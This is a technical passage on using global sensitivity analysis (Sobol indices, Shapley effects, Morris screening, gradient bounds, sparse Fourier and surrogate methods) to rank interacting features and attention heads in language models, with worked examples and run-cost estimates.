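For a single feature, $\Delta_u g$ is the gain from switching it on. For a pair, it is given by the four-run formula for the sign of an interaction. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.9$, so a high $p$ reduces the weight of interactions, and more so for larger sets. The average $E[\Delta_u g]$ also depends on $p$, because it is taken over the states of the other features.

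For the example score $g = (A \text{ or } B) + 0.5\,C$, raising the probability $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 moves C above A and B in the ranking by total index. The table also shows other probabilities and the other two measures. A and B have equal indices.

| Probability that each feature is on | A: first-order index | A: Shapley effect | A: total index | C: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
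| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The total indices tie at $p = 0.75$, the Shapley effects at about 0.63 and the first-order indices at 0.5. As $p$ approaches 1, the ranking approaches that of one-at-a-time ablation, because few runs remove more than one feature. With 16 features at $p = 0.9$, about half of the runs remove at most one. At $p = 0.5$, runs remove eight on average.

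Studies should choose $p$ to suit the question and always report it. A high $p$ suits questions about a model working almost normally, and a lower one is better at exposing redundancy. Running the study at two values, such as 0.5 and 0.9, is better still, because a feature whose rank falls sharply as $p$ rises probably has a backup. Ma and colleagues repeated part of their study at $p = 0.75$, with nine combinations of model and behaviour. In all nine, including interactions between pairs of features still improved predictions of how feature combinations would rank. This is evidence of interactions at both settings, but it doesn't test whether individual features keep their order.

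A continuous multiplier can replace the on/off mask. The researcher draws a number $m_i$ from a range and sets the feature's value to $m_i z_i$, so 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged and anything above 1 amplifies it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses this form of intervention with fixed multipliers, including zero, and freezes the attention patterns so that only effects through the MLP layers remain. Unlike an on/off mask, a range of multipliers can reveal a threshold or a score that peaks at the feature's normal strength.

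However, the result depends on the width of the range. For a linear effect, doubling the range of one feature's multiplier quadruples the variance it contributes. Smaller interventions also tend to interact less. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the response became closer to additive in eight of nine cases. A multiplier has no effect on an inactive feature, since any multiple of zero is zero. To study such a feature, the researcher has to add its direction to the model's activations, as Ma and colleagues did in a separate test that switched 16 published steering directions on and off.

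The remaining option is to take each feature's replacement value from another prompt, called a donor. The choice of donor determines what the ranking is about. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss a sentence about John and Mary that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to". A donor with the same structure but different names shows where the model stores the names. If the donor instead makes Mary the giver, the result is about who receives the milk and where that name appears in the sentence. A feature with the same value on both prompts gets an index of zero, even if the behaviour depends on it. If each feature has its own donor, the combined values may not occur on any real prompt.

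### Correlated features

The variance splits cleanly only if the feature states are independent. In an engineering study, inputs such as rainfall and river level are correlated, but a researcher who intervenes on a network can make the features independent by drawing each state separately. But if two features always fire together on real text, half of the runs at $p = 0.5$ will contain one without the other. Such activations may be off-manifold, which is worth checking before relying on the ranking.

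Drawing from the features' true joint distribution avoids these states, but the indices no longer divide the output variance into separate shares. In the three-feature example, let A and B always be on or off together, each half the time, with C independent. Knowing A now determines "A or B", so the first-order indices are 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, which sum to 1.8. A's total index is 0 because B's state already reveals A's, and B's is 0 for the same reason. Discarding features with low total indices would therefore remove both A and B.

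*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) uses a linear model to explain the difficulty of attributing variance to correlated inputs. The variance of $\beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2$ includes the term $2\beta_1\beta_2\,\text{Cov}(X_1,X_2)$, which belongs to neither input alone, so we need a rule to allocate it.

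Grouping is the simplest remedy. If A and B are treated as one variable, the group gets 0.8 and C gets 0.2, so the shares sum to 1 again. But as Il Idrissi and colleagues note, the group's members are then no longer measured individually.

Conditional sampling draws new values for some features from their distribution given the others, so every state is realistic. Samplers usually save effort by combining parts of two independent draws, but *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) points out that these combinations no longer follow the joint distribution when inputs are dependent. Its adapted method still needs only $(K+1)N$ runs to estimate the Shapley effects of $K$ inputs from $N$ samples. A researcher working with SAE features would first have to learn the conditional distributions from data, which is the hard part. Conditional sampling also doesn't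 determine how to divide the variance that features share, so it must be combined with one of the measures below.

Saha and colleagues restore independence by writing each input as a function of independent noise terms and dividing the variance among those terms. They compare this to a relay race in which a runner who receives the baton late is responsible only for any further delay. Their method assumes that the inputs have no hidden common causes, but features in the same layer normally do, because earlier layers drive all of them.

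Another approach gives each feature four indices: a first-order and a total index that include effects through correlation, and two matching indices that exclude them. In the example from Bénesse and colleagues, the first two indices of $X_1$ are positive and the other two are zero, which correctly shows that $X_1$ acts only through its correlation with $X_2$. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider this approach difficult to implement.

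Shapley effects stay non-negative and sum to 1 under any correlation. When A and B are always in the same state, the effects are 0.4 for each of them and 0.2 for the third feature. But Shapley effects can credit a feature that has no effect on the score. If the score used A but not B, and B copied A, each would still get 0.4. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* lists this among their limitations, and it is a serious one for anyone who wants a causal ranking.

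Generalised decompositions keep one term for every subset of features but only require each term to be orthogonal to functions of smaller subsets of its features. The terms for A and B may therefore still be correlated. Shares that include these covariances can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret. For on/off features, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, give explicit formulas for the terms and prove that the result is unique if every combination of states has a positive probability. Sparse features are unlikely to meet that condition, since many combinations never occur on real text. The number of terms also doubles with each added feature. In a companion paper, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere and colleagues (2026) put the limit for an exact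 solution at about 10,000 configurations, or 13 on/off features.

Independent masks are the most defensible choice for a causal question about a single prompt, with any features that almost always fire together masked as a group. Such a question concerns what the later layers do with the features, not how the features come to be correlated in ordinary text.

### Choosing a score

A logit difference takes one forward pass, has no random noise and registers small effects. For questions with several right answers, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) takes the average logit of the correct answers minus the average logit of the other valid ones. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) records only whether the correct token outranks a list of alternatives, which is also deterministic and needs no judge. That paper also reports the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability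 distribution is from another, because a model can keep the right answer while its other predictions change. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary but can fail numerically. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found infinite values for the small model Pythia-160M because rounding had turned tiny probabilities into exact zeros.

The scale of a score can create interactions. Suppose two features each add 3 to a logit difference that is 0 without them, and only two answers are possible. The probability of the right answer is 99.8% with both features, 95.3% with one and 50% with neither. The effects add exactly in logits, but removing one feature lowers the probability by less than 5 percentage points and removing both lowers it by almost 50, so either feature alone appears nearly sufficient. At $p = 0.5$, a quarter of the variance in probability comes from an interaction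 that is absent from the logits. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of score also changed results in a factual recall test on GPT-2 XL, where the last token of the subject accounted for more of the effect when they measured probability instead of the logit difference. Reporting several scores helps readers see such shifts, and *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* gives its comparisons for six scores, two replacement rules and two prompt distributions.

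Some behaviours, such as giving harmful or evasive replies, can't be measured at a single token. The researcher has to generate whole replies and have a person or another model grade them, or record how often the model refuses. These scores measure the behaviour directly, but each takes many forward passes and includes the grader's errors. A substitute that needs less computation is the log-probability of a standard refusal opening minus that of a compliant one. This difference has no random noise, but it is misleading if the model apologises first and then complies.

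### Random noise in generated text

A model that samples its tokens can give different replies under the same mask, which adds variance that no feature explains. Simulators with internal randomness have the same problem. *Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020) describes two ways to handle it: analysing the average output over the noise, or treating the noise as an extra, unobserved input. *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* (2020) includes a third, which is to fix the noise and compute the indices for that one realisation. Fixing the random seed makes a study repeatable, but another seed may give a different ranking.

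Untreated noise inflates total indices. Suppose that sampling adds noise with a variance of 0.25 to the three-feature example at $p = 0.5$, equal to the variance the features produce. The total index compares pairs of runs that differ in one feature, but the noise now differs between them too. A's total index rises from 0.5 to 0.75, C's rises from 0.25 to 0.625, and a feature with no effect gets 0.5. The ranking doesn't change, but a cutoff meant to discard features with no effect would keep them all. First-order indices shrink, with A's falling from 0.25 to 0.125.

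Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018), in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output*, correct for this by adding a dummy input that has no effect. Its total index $T_0$ is then the noise's share of the variance, and the corrected indices are

$$S_i = \frac{S_i^{\text{noisy}}}{1 - T_0}, \qquad T_i = \frac{T_i^{\text{noisy}} - T_0}{1 - T_0}$$

For A, this gives $(0.75 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5$, the noise-free value. Their derivation assumes that the noise adds to or multiplies the score and doesn't depend on the inputs. A refusal recorded as 0 or 1 violates that assumption, because its noise is greatest when the model is equally likely to refuse or comply. The algebra still holds for ranking features by their effect on the *probability* of refusal, because that probability is the average of the recorded values under a given mask.

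The correction magnifies estimation errors because it divides by $1 - T_0$. In Kotlyarov and Prikhodko's tests, the corrected estimates had much less bias but more variance. Averaging several replies per mask reduces the noise itself. With ten replies, the index of a useless feature in the example would drop from 0.5 to 0.09 before any correction.

### Rare outcomes

Variance is a poor measure of influence on rare harms. A harmful reply with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs. If a general harmfulness score has a variance of 1 and the reply raises it by 3 points, the reply adds less than 0.01 to the variance. A feature that affects only this reply therefore has a total index below 0.01, even if it controls the reply completely. A researcher who drops features with small indices would probably drop this one.

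Reliability engineers, who study events such as structural failures, avoid this by changing the score. In target sensitivity analysis, the output is 1 if the original score exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. If $P$ is the probability of exceeding it, the first-order index becomes

$$S_i^{\text{target}} = \frac{\text{Var}\big(P(g > t \mid X_i)\big)}{P(1-P)}$$

and the total index changes in the same way. The denominator is now the variance of the rare event alone, so ordinary variation no longer dilutes the result. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, distinguish this from conditional sensitivity analysis, which looks only at runs beyond the threshold. For a harmful reply, the target version finds the features that decide whether it occurs, and the conditional version finds those that make it better or worse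 once it does. Il Idrissi and colleagues extend the target version to correlated inputs with target Shapley effects.

Total indices are particularly important here. If a harm occurs exactly when ten particular features are all off, then at $p = 0.5$ it occurs in one run in 1,024. Each of the ten features has a target total index of 0.5 but a target first-order index of only 0.001. Such a gap is typical of rare outcomes under such masks. If the states of $k$ features fully determine an outcome, its probability is a multiple of $1/2^k$. An outcome as rare as 1 in 1,000 must therefore involve about ten features or more, unless the prompts or the sampling of text make it rare.

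The harm is equally rare whichever score is used. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* gives the rule of thumb that estimating a probability of $10^{-r}$ to within 10% takes $10^{r+2}$ random runs, or 100,000 for an outcome at 1 in 1,000. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing failure-prone states more often and then reweighting them. Subset simulation raises the threshold in steps, starting each step from the states that passed the last one. It needs a graded score, such as the log-probability of a harmful reply, because a yes-or-no verdict has no intermediate thresholds.

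With even a modest collection of harmful runs, we can compare how often each feature is off in those runs with how often it is off overall. In the ten-feature example, the figures are 100% and 50%, an obvious difference even though the first-order index is tiny. Raguet and Marrel trace this approach to 1980 work in environmental science by Spear and Hornberger, who pointed out that it has trouble with interactions.

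Moment-independent measures drop variance altogether and compare whole distributions of scores. The best known is Borgonovo's delta, which *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) writes as

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\,E\left[\int \big|f(y) - f(y \mid X_i)\big|\,dy\right]$$

Here $f(y)$ is the density of the score over all runs, and $f(y \mid X_i)$ is its density when feature $i$ has a given state. Delta is zero if knowing the feature's state doesn't change the distribution. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends delta to scores that take only a few distinct values.

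Delta can detect effects that leave the average unchanged. Suppose the score is 0 when A is off and, when A is on, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on B. The mean is 0 in both cases, so A's first-order index is 0, but its delta is 0.5. But delta misses some pure interactions. If the score is 1 when exactly one of A and B is on, its distribution is the same whether A is on or off, and both deltas are 0 even though both total indices are 1. Versions of delta for groups of inputs exist, but *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) describes them as cumbersome to interpret.

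Delta doesn't solve the problem of rare harms either. A feature that affects only one reply in 1,000 can barely change the overall distribution, so its delta is at most 0.002. Cramér–von Mises indices have the same weakness because, as Bénesse and colleagues show, they are averages of target first-order indices over all thresholds, with the most weight where scores are most common. To rank features by their influence on a rare harm, the researcher has to use target indices with the threshold set at that harm.

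## Estimating the indices and keeping the cost down

With $K$ on/off features there are $2^K$ possible states. Running every state gives every index exactly, and for 13 features or fewer this takes at most 8,192 runs per prompt. Twenty features have more than a million states, so larger studies estimate the indices from a sample of states.

### The standard procedure

The usual design arranges the sampled states so that pairs of runs differ in a controlled way. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) describe this design in *sensobol*, their paper on the software package of the same name.

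1. Draw two matrices of random states, $M$ and $M'$, each with $N$ rows and one column per feature. A row lists which features are on in one run.
2. For each feature $i$, build a hybrid matrix $M^{(i)}$ by copying $M$ and replacing column $i$ with column $i$ of $M'$.
3. Run the model once for every row of every matrix and record the score.
4. Compare the scores of rows that have the same row number in different matrices.

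Row $j$ of $M$ and row $j$ of $M^{(i)}$ can differ only in feature $i$, so comparing their scores gives the total index. Row $j$ of $M'$ and row $j$ of $M^{(i)}$ share feature $i$ and have independent draws of everything else, so comparing them gives the first-order index. Jansen's estimators use squared differences for both:

$$\hat T_i = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[g(M_j)-g(M^{(i)}_j)\big]^2, \qquad \hat S_i = 1-\frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[g(M'_j)-g(M^{(i)}_j)\big]^2$$

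Here $\hat V$ is the variance of the scores from $M$ and $M'$. Saltelli's estimator for the first-order index uses a product instead:

$$\hat S_i = \frac{1}{N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(M'_j)\big[g(M^{(i)}_j)-g(M_j)\big]$$

The earlier three-feature example has $g = (A \text{ or } B) + 0.5\,C$, with every feature on half the time. The table applies Jansen's formula for the total index of feature A to four rows.

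| Row | State in $M$ (A, B, C) | New draw of A | Score in $M$ | Score in $M^{(A)}$ | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on, on, off | off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | on, off, on | off | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | off, off, off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | off, on, on | on | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 1. Dividing by $2N = 8$ and by the true variance of 0.25 gives 0.5, which is A's exact total index. Four rows gave the exact value only by luck. The squared difference is 1 when B is off and the new draw changes A. This happens in a quarter of rows on average, but a sample of four will often contain no such row or two of them. The standard error of A's estimate is about 0.09 with 100 rows and 0.03 with 1,000, ignoring the error in the estimated variance. Since C's total index is 0.25, 100 rows are usually enough to rank A above C, but too few to estimate either index well.

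Many other estimators exist, and Puy and colleagues include four for first-order indices and eight for total indices. Jansen's is a common choice for total indices, and *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) prefers it for its numerical stability and lower variance, particularly in strongly nonlinear models. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes that Saltelli's formula is the accurate one for small first-order indices. For example, if a feature has no effect, its rows in $M$ and $M^{(i)}$ have identical scores, so every term in Saltelli's sum is exactly zero, whereas Jansen's first-order formula subtracts one noisy estimate of the variance from another. Saltelli's formula multiplies by the raw score, so subtracting the average score first helps. With either formula, sampling error can push the estimated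 first-order index above the estimated total index, although the true first-order index never exceeds the true total index.

Quasi-random sequences often reduce the number of rows needed, because they fill the space of states more evenly than random numbers do. The best known was also invented by Sobol'. To produce an on/off mask, the researcher turns a feature on when its number, between 0 and 1, is below $p$. Both matrices should come from one sequence with $2K$ columns, because using the same $K$-column sequence twice would make them identical and every difference zero. Puy and colleagues call quasi-random numbers the safest choice for a function of unknown behaviour, but note that random numbers can be more accurate when high-order interactions are important. The advantage of quasi-random numbers is probably smaller for masks than for continuous multipliers, since rounding to on or off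 discards much of the evenness.

Bootstrap intervals show how much the estimates might change with a different sample. The researcher draws $N$ rows with replacement, keeps each row's scores together, recomputes the indices, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, and the procedure requires no further model runs. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) uses 100 resamples in an example with 17 inputs and 10,000 rows. The same resamples show how often one feature outranks another, which is more useful for a ranking than two separate intervals.

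A bootstrap can't detect an effect that the sample missed. Suppose a feature matters only when ten others are all off. At $p = 0.5$, only one row in 2,048 meets that condition and changes the feature, so 1,000 rows have a 61% chance of containing none. If they contain none, every resample gives an index of zero and the bootstrap interval has no width.

### What a full study costs

The two matrices take $2N$ runs and the hybrids take $NK$, so the total is $N(K+2)$, often written $N(d+2)$ with $d$ for the number of inputs. With $N = 1{,}000$, 16 features need 18,000 runs per prompt, and a dictionary of 16,384 features needs 16,386,000. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing one ablated version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 120 questions took about 1.7 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip. At that speed, 18,000 runs would take 8.5 hours and 16,386,000 would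 take 322 days.

Interactions between pairs of features are even harder to estimate. Adding the reverse hybrids, which copy $M'$ except for one column taken from $M$, gives every second-order index in $N(2K+2)$ runs, because the hybrid for feature $i$ and the reverse hybrid for feature $j$ share only those two columns. With $N = 1{,}000$, that is 34,000 runs for 16 features and their 120 pairs. But 16,384 features form 134,209,536 pairs. Even if none of them interacted, testing each pair at a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 6.7 million.

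Generating text multiplies these figures because each token takes one pass through the model. With 200-token replies, 18,000 masks need 3.6 million passes per prompt, or 36 million with ten replies per mask to reduce sampling noise. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids generation by measuring the probability of the model's original reply under each mask, which takes a single pass over that reply. This helps identify which features support the original reply, but it doesn't show whether the reply the model would write under the mask is harmful.

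If the researcher edits features only at the last token position of one layer, nothing changes in earlier layers or at earlier positions, so each run only has to recompute that position in the later layers.

A separate study of 16 features on each of 50 prompts would take 900,000 runs. If the same features are of interest on every prompt, the researcher can instead spread the rows over the prompts, using one prompt for all 18 runs that make up a row. Differences between prompts then cancel in the numerator of Jansen's total-index formula. To keep them out of the denominator too, the researcher should compute the variance as half the average squared difference between $g(M_j)$ and $g(M'_j)$, which is how *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* gives the estimator. Twenty rows on each of the 50 prompts take 18,000 runs in total and give usable pooled indices, but twenty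 rows are too few to rank features reliably on any single prompt.

The smallest usable $N$ depends on the purpose of the study. Fel and colleagues used 32 rows for 121 image regions, or 3,936 runs. In a test with 49 regions, they compared rankings from fewer runs with a ranking from 10,000 runs. The rank correlation was 0.8 after 1,000 runs, or about 20 rows, and 0.97 after 7,000.

### Morris screening and group testing

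If most features have little influence, estimating all their indices precisely wastes runs, so a quick screening pass discards those features first. The statistician Max Morris published the most widely used screening method in 1991. It starts from a random state and flips one feature at a time, keeping each change, until every feature has flipped once. For $K$ features, this sequence, called a trajectory, takes $K+1$ runs. It gives one elementary effect per feature, which is the change in the score when that feature flips in one random background. Four to ten trajectories are typical. The average size of a feature's effects measures its influence, and their spread indicates whether that influence depends on other features. Ten trajectories take 170 runs for 16 features and 163,850 for 16,384.

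Morris screening changes one feature at a time, as ordinary ablation does, but from many starting states. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (2017) points out that each term in Jansen's sum is an elementary effect, so Morris screening is closely related to the total index. For features that are on half the time, elementary effects differ from ablation drops only in sign, so the earlier formula for the total index applies to them. Flipping a feature is also more efficient than redrawing its state, since a redraw leaves it unchanged half the time.

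For on/off features, Morris screening amounts to estimating total indices from a very small sample, and it fails when that sample includes no setting in which a feature matters. Feature A affects the score only when B is off, and ten trajectories have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing this. If A had three backups and mattered only when all three were off, ten trajectories would miss its effect 26% of the time. With ten backups, they would miss it 99% of the time.

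Group testing checks many features at once. The researcher draws new states for all the features in a group, leaves the rest as they were, and puts the squared change in output into Jansen's formula. This gives the group's total index, which is at least as large as that of any member. If a group's index is 0.01, no feature in it has an index above 0.01, so the researcher can discard the whole group. The researcher splits groups with larger indices in half and tests each half. If 8 of 1,024 features matter, starting with eight groups of 128 finds them in at most 120 tests.

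Testing features in groups saves model runs only if a few features have most of the influence. If many features each have a small effect, nearly every group has to be split, and the group tests only add runs. The features within a group must also be drawn independently, because switching them all off together could miss two features that change the score by +1 and −1. Features outside the group must vary too. Otherwise, if A and B were in different groups, each would mask the other's effect, as happens under one-at-a-time ablation.

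### Gradient bounds

A gradient shows how quickly the score changes as each feature changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every feature in a layer. For the multiplier $m_i$, the rate is $\partial g/\partial m_i = z_i\,d_i \cdot \nabla_h g$, so the researcher computes $\nabla_h g$ once and takes its dot product with each feature's contribution, $z_i\,d_i$. Each gradient needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation. A thousand gradients therefore take about as much computation as 3,000 forward passes, whether there are 16 features or 16,384.

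The link to the total index is a Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function can vary given the size of its slope. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, give it as

$$T_i \le \frac{C(\mu_i)}{\text{Var}(g)}\;E\left[\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The expectation is the derivative-based sensitivity measure of input $x_i$. The constant $C(\mu_i)$ depends only on $\mu_i$, the distribution from which the researcher draws that input. For a Gaussian it equals the variance $\sigma^2$, and for a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 it is $1/\pi^2$, or about 0.10. The bound also covers interactions, because the proof applies the one-dimensional inequality to the sum of all decomposition terms that involve $x_i$, with the other inputs fixed, and then averages over those inputs.

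If the right-hand side is below 0.05, the total index must be as well, so the researcher can discard the feature. A large right-hand side proves nothing, because the true index may be anywhere below it. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent standard Gaussians and let

$$g = X_1 + 0.2\sin(10X_2)$$

$X_1$ accounts for 98% of the variance and its bound is 0.98. $X_2$ accounts for only 2%, but its bound is 1.96 because the small ripple is steep, so ranking by the bounds would put $X_2$ first. The bound is exact for a linear function of Gaussian inputs, such as $X_1 + X_2$, where it equals the true index of 0.5 for each input.

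*On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024) tightens the bound by giving slopes more weight in some parts of the range than in others. If a feature's average effect only rises or only falls, the researcher can fit the weights to an estimate of that effect. A related expansion gives lower bounds, so the researcher can order two features whenever one's lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends the upper bounds to groups of inputs that are correlated within the group but independent of other groups, as with features that often fire together.

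None of these bounds applies to on/off masks. Roustant and colleagues explain the problem with an input that is uniform on (0, 1) and (2, 3). A function can equal 0 on the first interval, rise in the gap, and equal 1 on the second. Its slope is zero wherever the input can be, yet its value varies, so no finite constant makes the bound hold. A mask that allows only 0 and 1 has the same kind of gap. Gradient screening therefore requires continuous multipliers, and a small index under those multipliers doesn't guarantee a small one under masks.

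Sampling can also make the bound fail. The inequality holds for the true average squared slope, but a few hundred gradients may all miss a narrow threshold where the score jumps. The estimated bound is then too low, and the researcher may discard an influential feature.

### Regression and surrogates

Regression on random coalitions uses every run to estimate every feature's effect, whereas the standard design uses most of its runs for only one feature each. The researcher draws random masks, records the scores, and fits an equation with one coefficient per feature and, optionally, one per pair. If each feature is on half the time and coded as $\pm1$, as in the three-feature example, each squared coefficient divided by $\text{Var}(g)$ is that term's share of the variance. The coefficients also give the sign of each interaction, which the indices omit.

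A model with all the pairs among 16 features has 137 coefficients, so Ma and colleagues could fit one with 256 coalitions and keep another 128 for testing. With 200 features, the model has 20,101 coefficients. Fitting a model that large requires either more runs than coefficients or a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, as in LASSO regression. The penalty works well if only a few terms matter.

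Regression fails when important terms are missing. A first-order fit would give coefficients of zero to two features that matter only when exactly one of them is on. Noise can also make a fit with many pair terms show interactions that don't exist, because squaring turns random errors in the coefficients into positive shares. Testing on coalitions not used for fitting reveals both problems, because the average squared error there combines the variance from missing terms with the error from fitting too few samples, as Ma and colleagues show.

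*Compressed sensing* methods rely more heavily on the assumption that few features are important. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searches all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B for those used in mathematics, using only 300 evaluations and modelling no interactions. Removing the five heads it selected had about the same effect as removing the five that ProxySPEX, an interaction method described below, found among 96 heads with 500 evaluations. This shows that a first-order search can find a few important heads with few evaluations. It is weaker evidence about ProxySPEX, which used 5,000 evaluations for 96 heads in its original experiments.

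Regression is a surrogate, a fast-to-evaluate function fitted to a limited number of model runs. Polynomial chaos expansion is the version for continuous multipliers. It expresses the score as a sum of polynomials that are orthogonal under the intervention distribution, so a feature's total index is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms containing it, divided by the variance. For on/off features it reduces to the regression above. With 16 multipliers and polynomials up to degree three, there are 969 coefficients. Leaving out higher degrees omits their variance, so Heredia and colleagues treat truncated sums as lower bounds.

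Gaussian processes, small neural networks and decision trees can also serve as surrogates. After fitting one, the researcher can run the full $N(K+2)$ design on it with very little computation. The resulting indices describe the surrogate, so their accuracy depends on the fit. By the definition of the total index, if a surrogate explains 95% of the score's variance without using a certain feature, that feature's total index is at most 0.05. The 95% has to be measured on fresh random states, and the remaining 5% could still include a small but important effect.

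### Sparse Fourier methods

For features that are on half the time, the coefficients of the full decomposition, such as the $-0.25$ on $s_As_B$, form the Fourier transform of the score. If only a few coefficients are large, we can find them without trying every subset.

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, designs its masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins, each containing the sum of many coefficients. When most coefficients are near zero, many bins contain only one large coefficient. To identify which subset of features that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with chosen features flipped. The coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its features are flipped, so a series of flips produces a pattern of signs. The flips follow an error-correcting code, which identifies the subset even if noise has reversed some of the signs. SPEX sorts the coefficients into bins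 in three independent ways and uses the ones it has already found to separate others that share a bin.

The number of runs is about $C\,2^b\,t\log n$ for $n$ inputs, where $C = 3$ is the number of sets of bins, $2^b = 256$ is the number of bins in each set, and $t = 5$ roughly limits how many inputs an interaction can include. Butler and colleagues put the number of runs at about 20,000 for 100 inputs. By the formula, 10,000 inputs would need only twice as many. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on up to about 1,000 inputs, which were words, sentences or image patches rather than internal features.

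SPEX can fail if the coefficients aren't sparse, which can happen when features are redundant. Suppose any one of eleven features is enough for a behaviour. Apart from the constant, the score then has 2,047 coefficients of equal size, one for every non-empty subset of the eleven, and more than half of them involve more than five features. A group like the eleven San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet could be redundant in this way.

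ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, so if three features interact, the pairs among them usually matter too. Butler and colleagues checked this on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one feature from the subset of a large coefficient, the smaller subset also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time on average. Their method fits boosted decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, to the scores from random masks. It then extracts the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees, and about 200 were enough to retain nearly all of the accuracy. On those two tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs and was three to five times faster overall, including the time to fit the trees.

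ProxySPEX outputs an "influence" score for each input, which is the sum of the squared coefficients of every subset containing that input. Dividing this score by the variance gives the total index, so ProxySPEX can produce a Sobol ranking for features that are on half the time.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on American history. They took three layers (96 heads) at a time and measured accuracy on 120 questions for each of 5,000 random subsets of those heads. Collecting the scores for one group of layers took about 2.5 hours. They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep. The resulting pruned network did better on other questions than networks that kept the heads chosen by the LASSO or the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted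 for more of the variance in later layers than in earlier ones.

Part of that interaction may come from the intervention itself. Butler and colleagues set some heads to zero, then multiplied the combined output of the layer's remaining heads by 32 divided by the number remaining. The effect of removing one head therefore depends on how many others in its layer are off, even if the heads would otherwise not interact.

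The hierarchy assumption can also be wrong. In a simulation with interactions among sets of five inputs and no lower-order effects among those inputs, the trees performed poorly. A tree adds one split at a time, so it is unlikely to split on a feature that has an effect only in combination with four others.

### Bandit sampling for the top features

Many studies only need to identify the top-ranked features. A "multi-armed bandit" approach concentrates the sampling on features whose place in the ranking is still uncertain. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses this approach to find the $k$ neurons or filters with the largest ordinary Shapley values in an image network.

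Their algorithm removes the filters one by one in a random order and records the change in performance at each removal. For each filter it keeps an average change and a confidence interval around it. In later rounds it measures only the filters whose interval contains the current $k$-th largest average. The algorithm stops when no interval contains that value, within a chosen tolerance. It also stops removing filters in a given order once performance falls below a threshold, and counts the remaining changes as zero.

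In a network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit needed fewer than 10,000 for most. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. Early stopping reduced the number of samples by about another factor of ten.

The sampling rule saves less computation when many features are nearly tied around the $k$-th place, because it remains unclear which of them belong in the top $k$. Early stopping assumes that a badly damaged network stays damaged as more features are removed, which is reasonable for classification accuracy, but a refusal score could fall and then rise again. The ordinary Shapley value averages signed changes, so a feature that raises the score in some states and lowers it in others can end up near zero. To rank by total index instead, a researcher could average the squared changes from random backgrounds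 and keep the same sampling rule. The confidence intervals would then need a known limit on the size of a change, because a feature with rare, large effects seems unimportant until one of those effects is sampled.

### A staged plan for 16,384 features

The table compares the number of forward passes per prompt required by the main methods, counting each gradient as three passes. The middle column is for a prompt with 200 active features.

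| Method | 16 features | 200 features | 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design, $N = 1{,}000$ | 18,000 | 202,000 | 16,386,000 |
| Ten Morris trajectories | 170 | 2,010 | 163,850 |
| 1,000 gradients | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
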